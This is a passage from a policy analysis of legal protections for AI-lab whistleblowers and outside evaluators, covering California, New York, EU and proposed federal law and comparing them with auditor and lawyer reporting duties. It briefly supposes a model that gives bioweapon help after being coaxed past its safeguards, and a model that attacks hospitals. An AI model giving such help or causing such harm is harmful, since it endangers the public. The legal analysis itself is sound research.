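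Equity ties employees to a developer at least as firmly as loyalty does, though it is not loyalty on any of these accounts. It has opposite effects under the two main theories of when to speak out. Under De George's fifth condition, an employee with $2 million at stake has a better excuse for silence than one with nothing at stake, because she risks more. On Davis's theory her position looks worse, since her shares may gain value from the wrong that her work supports. Much depends on how she would lose the money. If the company takes away her vested equity, it is punishing her, because that equity is pay for work she has already done. A fall in the share price after bad news is an ordinary risk of owning shares, though her colleagues would bear it too, including those who share her concern.

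## What legal protection do employees and outside evaluators have?

Larkfield's right to dismiss its researcher for reporting the network result, or to cancel her equity, depends on where she works, what her job is and whether anyone has broken a law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, no general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate laws for railways, food companies and some other industries, but none for AI. Courts in many states also forbid employers to fire someone for a reason that violates a clear public policy, but an employee can rarely tell in advance whether a court would apply that rule to her.

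State law therefore matters more, above all California's, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

### California: wide protection for reporting lawbreaking, narrow protection for reporting danger

California Labor Code section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for telling a government agency, or someone in the company with authority over her, about something she has reasonable cause to believe breaks the law. The section also bars company policies that prevent such reports.

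Section 1102.5 does much less for someone who reports a danger when no law has been broken. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that gives extremely effective help with making a biological weapon after a little coaxing past its safeguards. If the company releases the model anyway and a safety tester warns the government, the section protects her only if the company's conduct broke some law.

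SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, which is about as high as the FRONTIER Act's, and the harm must come about in one of a few listed ways. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the list in an earlier draft would not cover a model that gave excellent guidance on attacks with conventional explosives, and the final list would not cover it either.

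A late amendment also narrowed who is covered. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (San Francisco Public Press) that early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The final amendment limited the protection to employees, although contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. According to Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*, the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

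Larkfield's researcher meets that definition, and its billing employee doesn't. But SB 53 also prohibits some false statements about catastrophic risk, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. If the billing employee learns that Larkfield has published a false risk report, she can tell the state Attorney General and be protected. If Larkfield has published nothing about network attacks, she would be reporting a danger rather than illegal conduct, and neither law would clearly protect her. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, likewise distinguishes select employees' new rights to report catastrophic risks from the general protection all employees have.

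The contractor who read one strange transcript is in a worse position. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) warns developers that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly liable as employers. The contractor could therefore argue that he is Larkfield's employee, but he wouldn't know whether the argument worked until a court ruled.

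Both California laws make retaliation fairly easy to prove by the standards of employment law. The employee has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's action against her, but it need not be the only one. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A covered employee who wins under SB 53 can recover her lawyers' fees and damages for the harm she suffered, and can get a court order to stop the retaliation.

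*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with recognising the need for a secure reporting channel and requiring workplaces to post employees' rights. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, so a journalist or a rival developer can't obtain them that way.

### New York and the European Union

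The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes California's general law as narrower than New York's. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It has no billion-dollar threshold and covers former employees and individual contractors. An employee must usually try to notify her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. Illinois similarly protects an employee who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

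So if Larkfield had offices in both states, a tester in New York would be protected if she reported the explosives model, but her colleague in San Francisco might not be. This is odd, because much more AI development happens in California.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Directive sets a minimum that each country implements through its own laws, so details vary. It covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including former staff, the self-employed, board members, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered some harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. This puts a lighter burden of proof on the whistleblower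 than any of the American laws described here do.

The Directive protects reports of breaches, but in practice it leaves a smaller gap than section 1102.5 because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing a dangerous model without adequate precautions may therefore be a breach. The Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, so a European researcher at Larkfield needn't wait for the release before reporting. A researcher in San Francisco could send the same report to the AI Office, but she would find it hard to hold a Californian employer to a European ban on retaliation.

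### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would give AI workers across the country the same basic protection. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors in any role.

The bill protects three kinds of report. The first two concern poor security that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, and violations of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI. The third, which is the most important for safety findings, concerns "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

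Congress took the words "substantial and specific danger" from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees. Courts applying that law have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. A general fear of advanced AI would probably fail this test. Larkfield's network result should be much more likely to pass, because it concerns one model, one kind of attack and a release nine days away.

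The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is new to federal whistleblower law. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill by AIWI and a research group, the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete it. They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the employer responded badly to it. They say that because the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, the employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

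Their argument somewhat overstates the burden. The bill protects a report about conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be a violation, and this standard should apply to the employer's response as well as to the danger. The researcher would have to prove only that she had good grounds for thinking Larkfield's response was inadequate.

But the words also create a problem for the first person to notice a danger. Suppose the researcher sees the network result on Monday and tells her manager on Tuesday. Larkfield hasn't failed to respond, because nobody with the power to respond knew about the result until Tuesday. Read literally, the bill might not protect her report, although Larkfield and Congress should want early internal warnings. Deleting the words would solve this.

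The bill bars employers from retaliating by dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting, harassing or otherwise discriminating against someone in the terms of their employment or "post-employment". Covering post-employment matters for former staff, whose equity or references a developer may still control. The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors and colleagues with the authority to act, and it protects people who take part in official investigations.

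Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill doesn't protect an employee who helps a colleague make a report, or one who refuses an unlawful order. If Larkfield's head of safety refused to sign the risk report because it was false, and lost his job for it, he would have trouble claiming the bill's protection. They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. As written, it would protect a report that Larkfield had violated SB 53 only if the report also described a serious danger or a breach of federal law.

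### Proof, deadlines and relief

The bill uses the contributing-factor test for the burden of proof, taken from a law that protects airline workers, and the test works as it does in California. Suppose Larkfield fires the researcher for copying a test log to her laptop. If other employees had done the same and kept their jobs, Larkfield would probably lose.

She would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary hasn't decided within 180 days, she may sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill expressly applies the borrowed burdens of proof to Labor Department complaints, but not to court cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law against corporate fraud, expressly applies them to court cases too. A court would probably apply the same burdens under the bill, but one more sentence in the bill would prevent an argument about it.

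Before suing, an employee must file a complaint with the Secretary within 90 days, the limit set by the airline law whose procedures govern the complaint. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) and Gitau and colleagues both describe a six-year limit, but in the text that limit applies to lawsuits. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim.

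Under the bill, a successful whistleblower would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, compensation for other harm, and her legal costs. The bill would override any contract, company policy or condition of employment that waives these rights, including an agreement to go to arbitration before seeking relief.

Money that arrives years later may be little use to someone who can't pay her rent now. Gitau and colleagues recommend letting an official seek a court order keeping the employee in her job while the case continues. The airline law already provides part of this, since the Secretary can order a worker's reinstatement after a preliminary finding in her favour, and the employer's objection doesn't suspend the order. Congress could still state more clearly that AI workers would have the same remedy.

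They also propose presuming retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption with evidence, as in California's SB 497. This would help in cases like that of the executive whom OpenAI dismissed within weeks of her objections, where outsiders can't tell why she was dismissed. It would also give employees who expect to be fired for poor work a reason to file a report first, so it is important that employers can rebut the presumption.

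### The attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in its favour to the chair of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

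The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, wouldn't replace it, because none of the Act's nine sections forbids a developer to retaliate against employees. An employee could report a critical safety incident through the confidential channel, but the Act would give her no claim if Larkfield identified and dismissed her. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the Act, also cosponsors the House version of the whistleblower bill, so perhaps he expected Congress to deal with retaliation there.

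The FRONTIER Act would impose a civil penalty on a developer that knowingly published false statements in its report on a new model, and the whistleblower bill would protect employees and contractors who reported a violation. Without the whistleblower bill, employees in California could rely on section 1102.5, which covers violations of federal as well as state law. The FRONTIER Act would override some state rules on AI developers, but not general laws like this one.

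### What employees still lack: equity, visas and contracts that don't scare them

The federal bill's remedies are least certain for equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer with that pay, half of it in equity, is dismissed, earns nothing for two years, and then wins her case. Double back pay would be about $1.1 million if the court counts only her salary and $2.2 million if it also counts her equity. The difference could be larger if the company's value has risen.

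Gitau and colleagues would add "equity or equity-like compensation" to the bill's definition of back pay. They think the bill probably already lets an employee recover vested equity and count unvested equity in her damages, but courts have called such damages speculative, and one recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. The addition seems to be the least burdensome improvement available, since it adds no duty for a developer that doesn't retaliate. Vested equity deserves separate mention because a former employee has no job to be reinstated to and may have no lost pay to double.

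For an employee on a work visa, even a generous award may come too late. Many staff at AI developers have H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses her job normally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the United States. Under the federal bill, she couldn't go to court until 180 days after her complaint.

The bill's general ban on discrimination might cover a developer that withdrew an employee's visa sponsorship in revenge, but the bill doesn't mention immigration status, and the Secretary of Labor can't issue a visa. Gitau and colleagues would define such a withdrawal as retaliation. They would also require the Department of Homeland Security to let the employee stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending, once she presented credible documentary evidence. She wouldn't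 have to win her complaint to qualify. Without this protection, a developer could force her to leave the country before her case was heard. Some people would use weak complaints to gain time, but requiring documents should limit this.

Contracts can keep someone from reporting before any of these protections apply. The federal bill would prevent Larkfield from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but an employee who doesn't know that may assume the agreement is binding and say nothing. OpenAI's old exit agreements show how restrictive a contract can be, even if a court would not have enforced every clause.

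The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has a rule against silencing whistleblowers. Rule 21F-17 makes it unlawful to impede someone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can enforce the rule without showing that the agreement silenced anyone. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, covering any agreement that a person could reasonably understand as forbidding a protected report. California's SB 53 already bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, so it goes further than the federal bill on this point. Rule 21F-17 helps AI employees only if their finding also suggests a securities violation. Lawyers for OpenAI employees made that kind of argument to the SEC in 2024.

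Trade secrets are a harder problem because developers have a legitimate interest in protecting them. As the Institute for Law & AI notes, a law that protected every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's methods by hiring one of the rival's employees. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If Larkfield's risk report is false, the researcher can probably use this immunity to show the Attorney General her test log. If Larkfield has made no claim about network attacks, the danger she reports may not involve a violation, and the immunity may not apply. Congress should extend the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger.

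Developers might also ignore the law if breaking it cost them little, and a $2 million award would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and up to a year in prison for individuals who knowingly retaliate, or up to five years in aggravated cases. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million per violation, which executives would take seriously. The prison terms are harder to justify in ordinary cases, where a manager may have had several reasons for a dismissal, though the proposal requires intent to retaliate.

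### The evaluator gap

An outside evaluator's staff would get much less protection from the federal bill. They may see that a developer reported results selectively, or designed a test that was bound to understate a model's abilities. But they work for the evaluator, and Gitau and colleagues argue that they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work. Larkfield doesn't pay the individual tester, and in an unpaid partnership it doesn't pay the evaluator either.

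The bill leaves a smaller gap than this suggests, but still a serious one. Its definition of an employer isn't limited to AI developers, so it covers the evaluator, which pays the tester. The bill would therefore bar the evaluator from firing her for telling a regulator that Larkfield had broken federal law. It would not stop Larkfield from retaliating against her or the evaluator.

| | Developer's employee | Evaluator's employee | Evaluator as an organisation |
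|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone the developer employs or formerly employed | Covered against the evaluator, not the developer | Not covered |
| Findings covered | Poor security, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to serious danger | The same | None |
| Retaliation covered | Dismissal, threats, blacklisting and other discrimination | The same acts, if the evaluator commits them | None; the developer may end access or contracts |
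| What must be proved | The report was a contributing factor | The same | No claim available |
| What a winner recovers | Job, double back pay, damages and costs | The same, from the evaluator | Nothing |

The bill also protects internal reports only when they are made within the reporter's own employer. Larkfield's researcher is therefore protected when she warns Larkfield's head of safety. If the evaluator's tester warns him, this protection doesn't apply because he works for a different company, even though an evaluator should normally tell the developer first.

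Gitau and colleagues rely on two precedents. One is the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Lawson v. FMR*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees who reported fraud at publicly traded companies, and the Court held that it also covered employees of those companies' contractors and subcontractors. Earlier, Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the provision together, had protested that the Labor Department was reading it too narrowly. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress responded in 2010 by amending the law to cover subsidiaries.

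The other precedent is a statute that protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients when they report wrongdoing, even though the government doesn't employ them.

*Lawson* and the federal contractor statute both show that Congress can protect people who work for a contractor. But the employees in *Lawson* complained of retaliation by the contractor that employed them, not by its client, and the statute also mainly forbids retaliation by the contractor. They are therefore good precedents for the protection that the AI bill may already give an evaluator's testers against retaliation by the evaluator, but weaker precedents for a ban on retaliation by the developer.

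A more recent Senate bill, S. 874, is a closer parallel. It is meant to protect whistleblowers, including contractors, from reprisals ordered by federal employees. The Congressional Record shows that nobody objected when its sponsor asked the Senate to consider it. In AI, the equivalent reprisal would be a developer telling an evaluator to take a particular tester off the project. A ban on such requests would be simple to write, and there would be little reason to object to it.

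Outside evaluators already have some protection. The immunity for trade secrets isn't limited to employees, and since 2002 it has been a federal crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, to retaliate against anyone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues caution that this law covers few whistleblowing cases, and a dangerous capability usually isn't an offence.

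European law is better designed for this problem. The Directive covers information about any organisation a person is in contact with through work, not just her own employer. It also protects organisations that she works for, and lists early termination of a contract for goods or services as a form of retaliation. If Larkfield ended an evaluation in Europe because a tester had reported a breach of the AI Act, both the tester and the evaluator might have a claim.

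### Protecting an evaluator's access and contracts

Gitau and colleagues propose closing the gap in American law by protecting any "person", including an organisation, that a developer has given access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. The ban on retaliation would apply to any entity that could influence the person's work through a contract, whether or not it paid them. The person could sue in federal court.

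This would work well for blacklisting and threats but is harder to apply to lost access. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot at OpenAI, so an award of double back pay would give it nothing. A court could order OpenAI to restore Transluce's access, but a developer may have many lawful reasons for not renewing a short engagement, such as cost or a change in what it wants to test. If it had to prove those reasons by clear and convincing evidence every time, it might invite fewer evaluators.

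A narrower rule would cause fewer problems. It could permit a developer to let an engagement expire but prohibit ending it early because of a finding. If the developer did end an engagement early, the rule could require both sides to give a regulator their reasons within a few days. The regulator would then learn of the dispute while the finding was still recent.

Such a rule is needed even more for compulsory audits than for voluntary ones, because a developer required to have an auditor can still replace one it finds too strict. The FRONTIER Act places no limit on switching IVOs. Larkfield could respond to a harsh report by hiring a different IVO for the next assessment, unless the Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules prevented it.

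Evaluators also need the law to override gag clauses, at least for reports to government. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to report certain findings, so a contract could hardly forbid those reports. Developers may impose confidentiality requirements on IVOs only if those requirements are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill sets no such limit for the annual compliance auditor. An added sentence could void any contract term that stops an auditor or evaluator from reporting a serious danger to the government. This would help IVOs, compliance auditors and evaluators who work for smaller developers, and it needn't include a right to publish.

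### Does the FRONTIER Act protect careless IVOs?

The FRONTIER Act gives a licensed IVO immunity from all claims for loss that results when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed turns into harm. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The victim must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and can't demand documents from the IVO until the court has considered any early request to dismiss the case. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations can't be guilty of wilful misconduct.

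Suppose Larkfield's IVO sets up its network simulation carelessly, misses the model's ability and assures the government that Larkfield's precautions are adequate. The model later attacks a chain of hospitals, and 60 people die. Their families can't recover damages from the IVO, because carelessness isn't wilful misconduct. The hospitals couldn't recover their financial losses from the IVO even if it had committed wilful misconduct. Both could still sue Larkfield, since the bill gives developers no similar immunity.

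The drafters had a good reason to limit liability. METR's recent commitments of around $71 million would cover about 7% of the smallest property loss that the bill treats as catastrophic. Few nonprofits would accept a licence that exposed them to such claims, and insurers might refuse to cover these groups or charge more than they could pay. If no IVOs exist, the largest developers can't meet their duty to retain one. The drafters evidently took the risk of a shortage seriously, since the bill also requires an annual study of how many IVOs there are and what keeps others from entering the market.

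Losing its licence would be a real punishment for an IVO that verified an unsafe model, and the bill's ban on knowing misrepresentation deters lying. But neither measure compensates victims, and a regulator may not discover a careless assessment until after a disaster. Congress could keep most of the benefit of the immunity by allowing claims for gross negligence and capping the damages, for example at several times the IVO's fees for the engagement. It could then require IVOs to carry insurance up to the cap. The cap would make the liability predictable enough for insurers to price, and insurers would have a reason to check the IVOs' work.

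The immunity also gives an IVO near-complete protection if it wrongly stays silent and none if it wrongly raises the alarm. Suppose the IVO warns the Secretary of Commerce about an imminent danger, the Secretary suspends Larkfield's model for six weeks, and later tests show that the IVO was mistaken. Larkfield could sue the IVO for negligence or breach of contract over the lost sales, and the immunity wouldn't apply because no catastrophe had happened. The IVO would probably win by arguing that the law required the referral, but it would have to pay for its defence. The threat to its licence gives the IVO a reason to report, but Congress shouldn't leave it with conflicting incentives.

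A better immunity would cover any confidential report that an outsider made to the government in good faith and on a reasonable belief, whether or not the danger turned out to be real. It should also cover annual auditors and ordinary evaluators, who have no immunity under the bill, and it should name subcontractors. The bill makes subcontractors take on the IVO's duties for their part of the work but grants immunity only to licensed IVOs, so a small biosecurity laboratory could be required to report a danger without being clearly protected for doing so.

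## How do other professions decide who must report?

A subcontractor who had a duty to report a danger but no clear protection for doing so would face a conflict that is familiar in older professions. Auditors and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, and a pilot who reports a near miss may be reporting their own mistake. Lawmakers and professional bodies have settled these conflicts differently for different roles, and in a few cases there is some evidence of the effects.

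### British bank auditors: from a right to a duty

Johnson Matthey Bankers, a British bank, collapsed in 1984. Its auditors, Arthur Young, and its supervisor, the Bank of England, had both done their jobs badly. Many auditors had feared that talking to the Bank would breach their duty to their client, according to the House of Lords committee report *Auditors* (2011). In 1985, an inquiry chaired by the Bank's governor recommended that auditors and supervisors talk regularly, and that Parliament remove the confidentiality rules that stood in the way.

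Section 47 of the *Banking Act 1987* dealt with that fear. An auditor who in good faith gave the Bank information or an opinion relevant to the Bank's supervisory work broke no duty by doing so, whether or not the Bank had asked. The section didn't require anyone to report, but it let the Treasury write binding reporting rules for accountants if it found the professional bodies' own rules unsatisfactory.

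Auditors notified the Bank of suspected fraud and irregularities only twice in 1990, three times in 1991 and not at all in 1992, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1994), the official record of Parliament. The minister warned that people could interpret "suspected fraud and irregularities" in different ways. In January 1992 the government still saw no need to replace the professional bodies' guidance with its own rules, according to Hansard (1992).

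The case of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) changed the government's mind and led to a duty to volunteer information. Supervisors in several countries closed BCCI in July 1991, after what a minister later called perhaps the largest fraud in banking history. The decisive report, however, wasn't volunteered. The Bank of England had commissioned it from the accountants Price Waterhouse under a different section of the Act. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the inquiry, also criticised the Bank of England. According to extracts printed by The Independent, he found that it hadn't pursued the truth about BCCI rigorously enough and had relied too much on the auditors, although it could not delegate its duty to supervise.

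Bingham nevertheless recommended in October 1992 that the auditor's right to report should become a statutory duty, and the government accepted all his recommendations, according to Hansard. A parliamentary committee had already proposed the same change. It thought the right to report had worked well, but it wanted auditors, their clients and the regulator to have no doubt about what the auditor must do.

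The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales and other professional bodies required bank auditors to report their concerns before the law did, and The Independent found little dissent when the government proposed making this a legal requirement. The Treasury did so in *The Accountants (Banking Act 1987) Regulations 1994*, using its reserve power. In the preamble, the Treasury states that the accountants were not subject to satisfactory professional rules, although ministers had thought the opposite two years earlier. But the Treasury could use the power only on that condition, so the wording may reveal little about its view of the profession.

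When the House of Lords debated the change, Lord Henley said for the government that auditors of building societies, insurers and investment firms would get the same duty. The government did not require auditors to look for fraud. It wanted to clarify their position without changing their relationship with clients, and it thought the duty would work only if clients continued to trust them. Lord Eatwell called this a minimal response. He pointed out that local council auditors had to seek out wrongdoing and were appointed by an independent commission, while a bank's directors in effect chose its auditor (Hansard, 1994). Henley answered that councils, unlike banks, spend public money.

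That answer has looked weaker since 2008, when taxpayers had to rescue several banks. The Gujarat experiment's results were also consistent with Eatwell's earlier point about who appoints the auditor. In 1997 another government declined to extend the bank auditors' duty to other private-sector auditors (Hansard, 1997), so the duty remained limited to finance.

### What the British duty achieved

The current version of the duty is in *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001*. An auditor must tell the regulator if it reasonably believes that:

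- the firm has broken, or may have broken, a rule that applies to it, and the breach may be of material significance to the regulator in deciding whether to use its powers
- the auditor's information may be of material significance in deciding whether the firm still meets the conditions for its authorisation
- the firm may be unable to stay in business

The auditor must also report if it can't give the firm's accounts a clean opinion. Alongside this duty to report grave matters, the auditor keeps its older right to report lesser ones. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, it breaks no duty by giving a regulator information it learned as auditor, provided it acts in good faith and reasonably believes the information is relevant to the regulator's work.

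The duty made little visible difference in the financial crisis. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had taken over bank supervision, received no more reports from auditors than before, according to *Enhancing the auditor's contribution to prudential regulation* (2010), its joint paper with the Financial Reporting Council. The FSA understood that when something happened that might trigger the duty, the auditor would persuade the bank to notify the FSA instead of reporting it directly. Auditing standards required the auditor to report even if the company had already done so. The two bodies thought that leaving the report to the bank, if their information was right, put the client relationship ahead of the public interest.

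The regulator did at least learn of the problem, but it learned of it in the bank's words and didn't hear how worried the auditor was.

Informal contact had also broken down. In 2006 the FSA never met the external auditors of Northern Rock or HBOS, and it met Royal Bank of Scotland's auditor once. All three banks later needed rescuing. The House of Lords committee concluded that bank auditors were either culpably unaware of the growing dangers or had culpably failed to warn the supervisor. It wanted the law to require quarterly meetings. British regulators must now meet the auditors of certain institutions at least once a year and publish the number of meetings.

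The evidence is not enough to tell whether turning the right to report into a duty produced more reports. The official counts cover only suspected fraud in the three years before the change, and the 2010 paper gives no figures to compare with them. Reporting was rare under the right, and the FSA still called it low 16 years after the duty began.

A regulator did enforce the duty, though it took a long time. In August 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, fined the accounting firm PwC £15 million for failing to report its suspicions about London Capital & Finance, a company that sold bonds to the public. It was the FCA's first fine against an audit firm (FCA, 2024).

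The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that by 8 September 2016, PwC's client had failed to provide basic documents, a senior person there had been aggressive, and the audit team suspected fraud. On 13 September the team asked PwC's lawyers to check a draft email in case it tipped off the client. A week later the team sent a suspicious-activity report to the PwC department that handles money-laundering concerns. PwC then received more evidence, signed a clean audit opinion on 10 October, and never told the FCA about its suspicions.

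The FCA decided that PwC had to report the fraud it suspected in September, even if it later stopped suspecting it. This makes the duty fairly strict. Under a similar rule, an AI evaluator would have to report an alarming result even if a second test went better.

An early report from PwC to the FCA might have mattered a great deal, though nobody can know whether the FCA would have acted on it. London Capital & Finance had issued about £10 million of bonds by April 2016, and £237 million by the time it collapsed in January 2019. Investors had not yet handed over most of that money when PwC had something to report.

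### American auditors: the company gets the first chance

British law requires the auditor to report directly to the regulator. Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, gives the company several chances to act first. It applies to auditors of companies that file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

1. The auditor finds information indicating that an illegal act has occurred or may have occurred. It must work out whether this is likely and how the act might affect the accounts.
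2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows. If there is no such committee, the board must know.
3. The auditor then considers the response. It must report its conclusions to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company hasn't taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
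4. The company has one business day to notify the SEC, and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to give the SEC its own report. Resigning doesn't release it from this obligation.

If the auditor's report reaches the board on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by Wednesday. But the earlier stages have no fixed deadlines, so months could pass while the auditor waits to see whether management's response is good enough.

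Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over what it says in its report to the SEC. Section 10A has its own civil penalty, but only for auditors who wilfully fail to make that report or to resign as required. The SEC has to rely on its other powers against an auditor that never reaches the conclusions that start the process.

Auditors report in this order because management and the board can usually correct an illegal act faster than the SEC can, and most will want to once their auditor has written it down. The risk is that a dishonest board gets advance warning.

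Very few of these cases reach the SEC. The General Accounting Office, as Congress's audit agency was then called, counted 29 section 10A reports from 1996 to May 2003, or about four a year among thousands of companies. Those years included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The agency also found 919 announcements between January 1997 and June 2002 that companies were restating their accounts because of accounting irregularities. The gap is large, though not every restatement would call for a report. A restatement doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, and the company may have corrected the problem as soon as the auditor raised it.

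Several things could explain why there were only 29 reports. Companies may nearly always give in when threatened with a report, in which case the low number is a success. Auditors may have missed the illegal acts. They may have noticed them but avoided concluding that the acts were material or the company's response inadequate, since an auditor who wants to keep the client can make both judgements in the client's favour. Or they may have left quietly before the process got that far.

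The count alone isn't enough to tell these apart. An inspector could do so by sampling audits in which the auditor warned management about an illegal act and checking what management did next. Section 10A works if management nearly always fixed the problem, but it has a gap if management often did little and the auditor accepted this.

British auditors had a duty to report directly to the regulator, but they apparently got their clients to make the report instead, much as in the American system. Auditors in both countries seem to prefer threatening to go to the regulator over actually going. That may even be the best way to get a reluctant client to behave, but it leaves the regulator unaware of some problems.

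### Lawyers must report up and may report out

Company lawyers often learn about misconduct before auditors do, because executives ask them whether a plan is legal. In 2003, after the same scandals, the SEC introduced a rule for lawyers who represent listed companies before it, 17 CFR Part 205. The rule requires these lawyers to report misconduct within the company but only permits them to report it outside.

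The duty applies when there is credible evidence that would make it unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a material violation is reasonably likely. The violation may be past, continuing or about to occur. A lawyer therefore can't escape the duty by claiming private doubts that no competent colleague would share.

The lawyer must promptly report the possible violation to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it and, unless they reasonably find no violation, take reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, they must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably thinks telling the executives would be futile can go directly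 to the directors.

Junior lawyers have a lighter duty. A lawyer working under another lawyer's direction complies by telling that supervisor, who then takes on the duty. The junior may go further if they reasonably believe the supervisor has failed to comply.

A lawyer may, but does not have to, disclose a company's confidential information to the SEC without the company's consent. The lawyer may reveal only what is reasonably necessary to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, to stop the company from committing perjury or deceiving the SEC, or to repair the effects of a violation in which the company used the lawyer's services. The last ground resembles Michael Davis's idea that complicity gives a person more reason to speak, although the rule only permits disclosure.

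In 2002 the SEC proposed a stricter rule, which would have required an outside lawyer whose warnings the company ignored to resign in some cases and tell the SEC about the resignation. Lawyers objected that clients would stop asking for candid advice, and the SEC never adopted the proposal. A client who knows that a lawyer must inform the government may not ask whether a plan is legal, so the lawyer can't talk them out of an illegal one. This is the best argument for a right to report instead of a duty, but it applies to people whose job is to advise the client. It is much weaker for auditors, because their opinions are meant for other people.

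A lawyer who breaks Part 205 faces SEC penalties and can lose the right to practise before the agency. The rule protects lawyers who comply in good faith from discipline under inconsistent state rules, but gives them less protection against dismissal. A lawyer who believes they were sacked for reporting may tell the board, but any remedy must come from other laws.

### The accountants' code divides one profession by role

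A company's finance director, a junior bookkeeper and its external auditor may all be qualified accountants, and all three may notice the same bribe. The international ethics code for accountants has dealt with this since 2017 in provisions known as NOCLAR, short for non-compliance with laws and regulations. They cover breaches that affect the accounts directly and those that are fundamental to the business, including breaches of environmental and public safety law. What an accountant has to do depends on their position:

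- **External auditors** must discuss the matter with management and, where appropriate, the board, and advise them to correct it. They then assess the response and determine whether the public interest requires further action.
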